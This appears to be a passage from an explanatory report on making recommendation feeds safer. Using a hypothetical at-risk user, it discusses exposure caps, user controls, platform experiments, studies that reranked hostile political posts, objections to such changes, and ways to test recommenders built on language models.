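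**Capping repeated exposure.** If each video carries a 1% risk, showing Freya ten of them instead of a hundred lowers the chance of harm from 63% to about 10%. A cap also gives some protection against classifier errors, because it is easier to recognise that a video is about weight loss than to estimate its harm. If the service allowed two weight-loss videos in every ten, the ten diaries that the classifier missed could take only two places. But a cap can't prevent harm from the first video, or from videos that Freya finds by searching.

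Partnership on AI recommends ranking whole feeds instead of single items for a similar reason, since a model that scores items one at a time can't balance the mix of items in a feed. Cunningham and colleagues mention a change at YouTube that aimed to reduce "unhealthy" viewing among the 5% of users most exposed to it. That target fits Freya's case better than an average over all users, which could improve while her feed stayed the same.

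**Giving user controls more weight.** Suppose Freya has watched 60 of the 100 fasting diaries the service has shown her, and she presses "not interested" on the next one. If the service counts this as one more unwatched video, her estimated watch rate falls from 60% to 59.4% and the next diary still comes first. If the button instead halves the score of all similar videos for three months, the next diary's score falls to 0.30 and it comes last.

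User controls mainly protect the people who use them. Workshop participants estimated that, apart from following accounts, at most a few percent of users use such controls. Defaults affect far more people. According to an internal Meta document from 2021, 0.72% of people hid like counts when they had to turn the setting on, but 35% left them hidden when that was the default.

Even rare signals can improve the ranking for other users. In 2022, Facebook trained a model on negative feedback, such as clicks on the X in the corner of a post, to predict what people would dislike. Using its predictions in the ranking raised the "worth your time" survey measure by 3.3% and cut the prevalence of viral inflammatory content by 8 to 10%.

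### Results from platforms

Cunningham and colleagues report several changes that reduced engagement at first. YouTube lowered the ranking of videos that it classified as "trashy" or tabloid-style. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it had risen above that of a comparison group. Facebook instead removed some of the quality scores from the ranking for a random group of users. After a month, these users were more active than others, viewing about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active.

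Services usually test a change for one or two weeks before deciding whether to launch it. A test of that length would probably have counted against YouTube's change and in favour of removing Facebook's quality scores. Longer tests are therefore part of safety work, although these two cases don't show that every safer ranking eventually makes up for its short-term losses. Both accounts also come from company insiders or internal documents, and companies have more reason to publicise changes that worked.

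Using survey answers in ranking has measurably changed what people see. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook added predicted answers to a "worth your time" survey to its ranking of political posts, and views of misinformation fell by 12%. Changes in how people feel are much harder to detect. Hiding like counts on Instagram reduced reports of negative social comparison by 2% but had no effect on general well-being. According to Cunningham and colleagues, ranking changes typically move broad measures such as well-being and polarization by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months. An experiment needs about 6,300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.05 standard deviations.

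### Reranking hostile political posts

Researchers can now change a platform's feed without the company's help. For *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues did so with a browser extension for X during the 2024 US election campaign. A language model scored each political post on eight factors, including partisan animosity and opposition to cooperation between parties. Posts that showed at least four counted as hostile.

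Two parallel experiments, each with its own control group, began with three days of normal feeds. For the next week, one moved hostile posts down the feed and the other added more of them. The table gives the results from the 2024 preprint *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*, with 95% confidence intervals for the main outcome. The last three rows use scales from 0 to 100.

| | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
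|---|---|---|
| Participants, including controls | 727 | 529 |
| Exposure compared with controls | −91% | +23% |
| Warmth towards the other party afterwards | +2.11 (0.15 to 4.06) | −2.48 (−4.79 to −0.17) |
| Anger while using the feed | −5.05 | +5.13 |
| Sadness while using the feed | −3.68 | +4.38 |

Both intervals for warmth only just exclude zero, but opposite changes to the feed had opposite effects, so chance is a less likely explanation. A 23% rise in exposure had about as large an effect as a 91% fall, so the effect doesn't simply depend on the amount of exposure. One possible reason is that the added posts all matched the participant's own political side. The effects on anger and sadness were no longer significant in the final survey. Piccardi and colleagues last measured warmth the day after the experiment, so nobody knows how long the effect on warmth lasted.

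Showing people fewer hostile posts may reduce engagement. The preprint reports no significant change in time spent, likes or reposts. However, people with fewer hostile posts in their feeds liked 4.15% of posts, compared with 4.96% in the control group. That is 16% lower, but the experiment was too small to distinguish the difference from chance. The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*, an account of the published study, reports that people who saw fewer hostile posts spent slightly less time on X and gave fewer likes.

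### Larger and longer experiments

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, used the same technique on Facebook, Reddit and X for six months. They randomly assigned 9,386 people to the normal ranking or to one of five alternatives:

- move up posts that show qualities such as compassion and reasoning
- do the same, and also move down insults and outrage
- replace political posts with ones that challenge stereotypes of the two parties
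- replace political posts with ones that a language model expects both sides to value
- add news from 95 credible sources across the political spectrum

Across all five, an index of hostility between the parties fell by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and their warmth towards the other narrowed by 1.5 points out of 100. Stray, Baker and colleagues compare this with the 2.1-point change in the earlier experiment, but that figure measured only warmth towards the other party.

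The second and fifth rankings had the clearest effects on the index, at 0.042 and 0.044 standard deviations. Daily use fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit but rose by 0.32 minutes on X. So at least one platform's existing ranking wasn't maximizing the time people spent there, and a safer ranking need not reduce use.

People's reported experience of the platforms got slightly worse overall, by 0.038 standard deviations. Most of the decline came from the rankings that added news or challenged stereotypes. The ranking that moved down insults and outrage had no significant effect on experience, which makes it the most promising of the five. The experiment found no effect on well-being, knowledge of the news or support for political violence.

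Only three of the ten planned outcomes changed significantly, and the result for hostility passed only the 5% threshold, which one in twenty tests would pass by chance if there were no effect. The extension also worked only on desktop computers, while most people use social media on phones, so the effects were probably smaller than they would have been if the ranking had changed on phones too.

Brady and colleagues built three feeds for Bluesky and assigned 2,000 Republicans and Democrats to them for two months around the 2024 election. After the election, the engagement feed showed 57.3% more political posts than the chronological one, according to Kellogg Insight's *Can we take the doom out of scrolling*. The third feed, which limited the influence of extreme users, showed fewer toxic and political posts than the engagement feed. Northwestern University's *Researchers found that diversifying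 social feeds cut exposure to toxic content* (2026) reports that it did so without hurting the overall experience. The reduction mainly shows that the feed worked as designed. One referee of the original plan noted that the smallest effect on attitudes the experiment could detect was 0.10 standard deviations, while even the larger effects in earlier work were 0.03 to 0.06.

Whether an experiment finds an effect can depend on which outcome it measures. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) found that seven weeks of the algorithmic feed instead of a chronological one increased engagement and made political opinions more conservative. Stray, Baker and colleagues note that hostility between the parties didn't change. A test that measured only hostility would have missed the shift in opinions.

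All these experiments concern politics, so they provide no direct evidence about Freya. A test for her case should recruit people at risk of eating disorders. In the earlier example of a ranking that harms 2% of users, recruiting only from those users would cut the number needed in each group from about 157,000 to about 63. The test should also only reduce participants' exposure to fasting diaries, since deliberately showing them more would be indefensible.

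### Objections

Moving the diary down replaces Freya's choice with somebody else's judgement, which looks paternalistic. Every ranking favours some videos over others, so the service can't avoid choosing, but that doesn't justify every choice. A service intrudes less if it leaves the video available in search, explains the change and lets adults switch it off. Chenyan Jia, who worked on the X experiment, told Northeastern University that the researchers were concerned about censorship, so they removed nothing. However, 74% of participants in that experiment noticed no effect on their experience. They had agreed to take part, whereas users of a platform that quietly reranked political posts would not have agreed to it.

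People also disagree about what to promote. Few would defend recommending extreme fasting to someone with an eating disorder, but many would object to a company deciding how warmly they should feel towards a political party. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, people became warmer towards the other side and cooler towards their own, which some would count as a loss. Even a well-meant correction can mislead users: *Engagement-based algorithms disrupt human social norm learning* reports that, in simulated feeds, a ranking that favoured posts with support from both sides reduced emotional political content but led people to underestimate how common some of it was. A service has the best case for acting on its own when the harm is specific and widely recognised. For political goals, offering several feeds would leave more of the decision to users.

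The company can also choose a measurement that justifies a decision it has already made. Cunningham and colleagues warn that a platform can try different survey questions until an innocuous one supports a controversial change. Publishing the question and the intended use of the answers before collecting them would make this harder.

Creators will adapt to any new measure. If the service penalises certain words, the makers of fasting diaries can avoid them, just as sellers can rewrite product descriptions. Users already report and block posts strategically to influence what others see, and some platforms limit how much any one person's reports count. Surveys of randomly chosen users are harder to manipulate, because a group of activists can't decide who gets asked. The service should also keep one measurement out of the ranking, only for checking. If the predicted harm falls while that measurement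 stays the same, people have probably learned to evade the classifier.

A safer ranking sometimes loses engagement. The cooking video gets fewer views than the diary, and Freya may not stay longer in the end. The experiments suggest that the loss is often small, which weakens the claim that a platform would lose too much by ranking more safely. If the loss is permanent, the service has to accept it or wait for a law that requires every competitor to adopt a safer ranking too.

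### Recommenders built on language models

There seems to be little evidence on whether recommenders built on language models are safer or more dangerous in this respect. The survey by Wang, Cui and colleagues covers more than 200 studies and groups them under robustness, fairness, explainability, factuality, controllability and privacy. A model could do well on all six and still recommend the fasting diary, because the video is real, fits Freya's history and comes with a truthful explanation.

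Controllability is the most relevant of the six, because a user can tell such a system in plain words to stop recommending diets. But few people press even a single button, and workshop participants doubted that many would write full sentences. Testers should check whether the request still has an effect after a week of new viewing, since a model may follow it in one conversation but not in the next.

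Filters also need more care when a model generates item codes, because there may be no list of candidates to filter beforehand. The service then has to block codes during generation or remove items afterwards. If it generates ten items and removes eight, the user gets only two. If a harmful video shares its code with a harmless one, blocking the code removes both. Training a language model to refuse dangerous requests may not help either, because a code such as (7, 1, 4) contains no words that indicate danger.

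A basic safety test could use pairs of invented viewing histories that differ only in a few weight-loss videos. The tester would give both histories to the language model and to a conventional recommender with the same catalogue. People who don't know which system produced each list would then label the results. Repeating each request would show how much the lists vary by chance. The test should run for many rounds, adding simulated viewings to the history each time, because a single list can't show whether a feed narrows over several weeks.
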